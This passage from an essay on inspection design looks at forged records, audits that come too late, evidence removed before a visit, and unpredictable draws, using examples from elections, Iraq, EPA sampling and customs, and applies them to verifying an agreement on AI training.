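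A more capable inspectee is more likely to produce a false record that agrees with everything the inspector can check. Even perfect random selection doesn't help if the inspectee creates all the evidence, because every record the inspector might select may be forged. The inspector can reduce this risk by relying on evidence that the inspectee has never controlled, such as a sensor on the power supply or a customer's copy of an invoice.

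### When the audit comes too late

An audit of past conduct can deter a violation or correct its effects, but it cannot prevent harm that has already occurred. Elections avoid much of this problem because officials can audit a result before it takes effect. Georgia conducts its audits before certifying the results, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*. An agreement on AI could similarly forbid developers to deploy a system until inspectors had audited its training. But Shavit warns that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights without detection and run them on ordinary consumer hardware.

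Deterrence also depends on whether the inspector can still impose the penalty when the audit takes place. If a violation makes the inspectee powerful enough to ignore the inspector, a later audit will reveal the violation but lead to no penalty. An inspectee that expects this has no reason to comply, no matter how random the draw is.

The inspectee may also remove evidence between the draw and the visit, as UN inspectors found in Iraq. If Iraq had committed beforehand to hashes of the files that went missing, it could still have destroyed them, but it could not have replaced them unnoticed. The inspectors could then have treated every missing file as a violation. But hashes cannot prevent someone from moving a machine or cleaning a laboratory. For that, the inspector needs seals, cameras or guards, or has to make the draw on arrival.

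Sometimes the inspector can create a record where none exists. The EPA could run its air samplers every day, store the filters and choose at random at the end of each month which ones to analyse. Polluters would then have to treat every day as a possible monitoring day. The plan would cost more than the present one-day-in-six schedule because the samplers would run more often, but less than full daily monitoring because only one filter in six would be analysed. It would work only if the stored filters stayed reliable and nobody could tamper with them.

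Other conduct has to be caught in progress. Customs officers who search a boat the day after it unloads may find nothing. For such violations, the inspector still needs a draw that the inspectee cannot predict, and must keep the result secret until the inspection begins.
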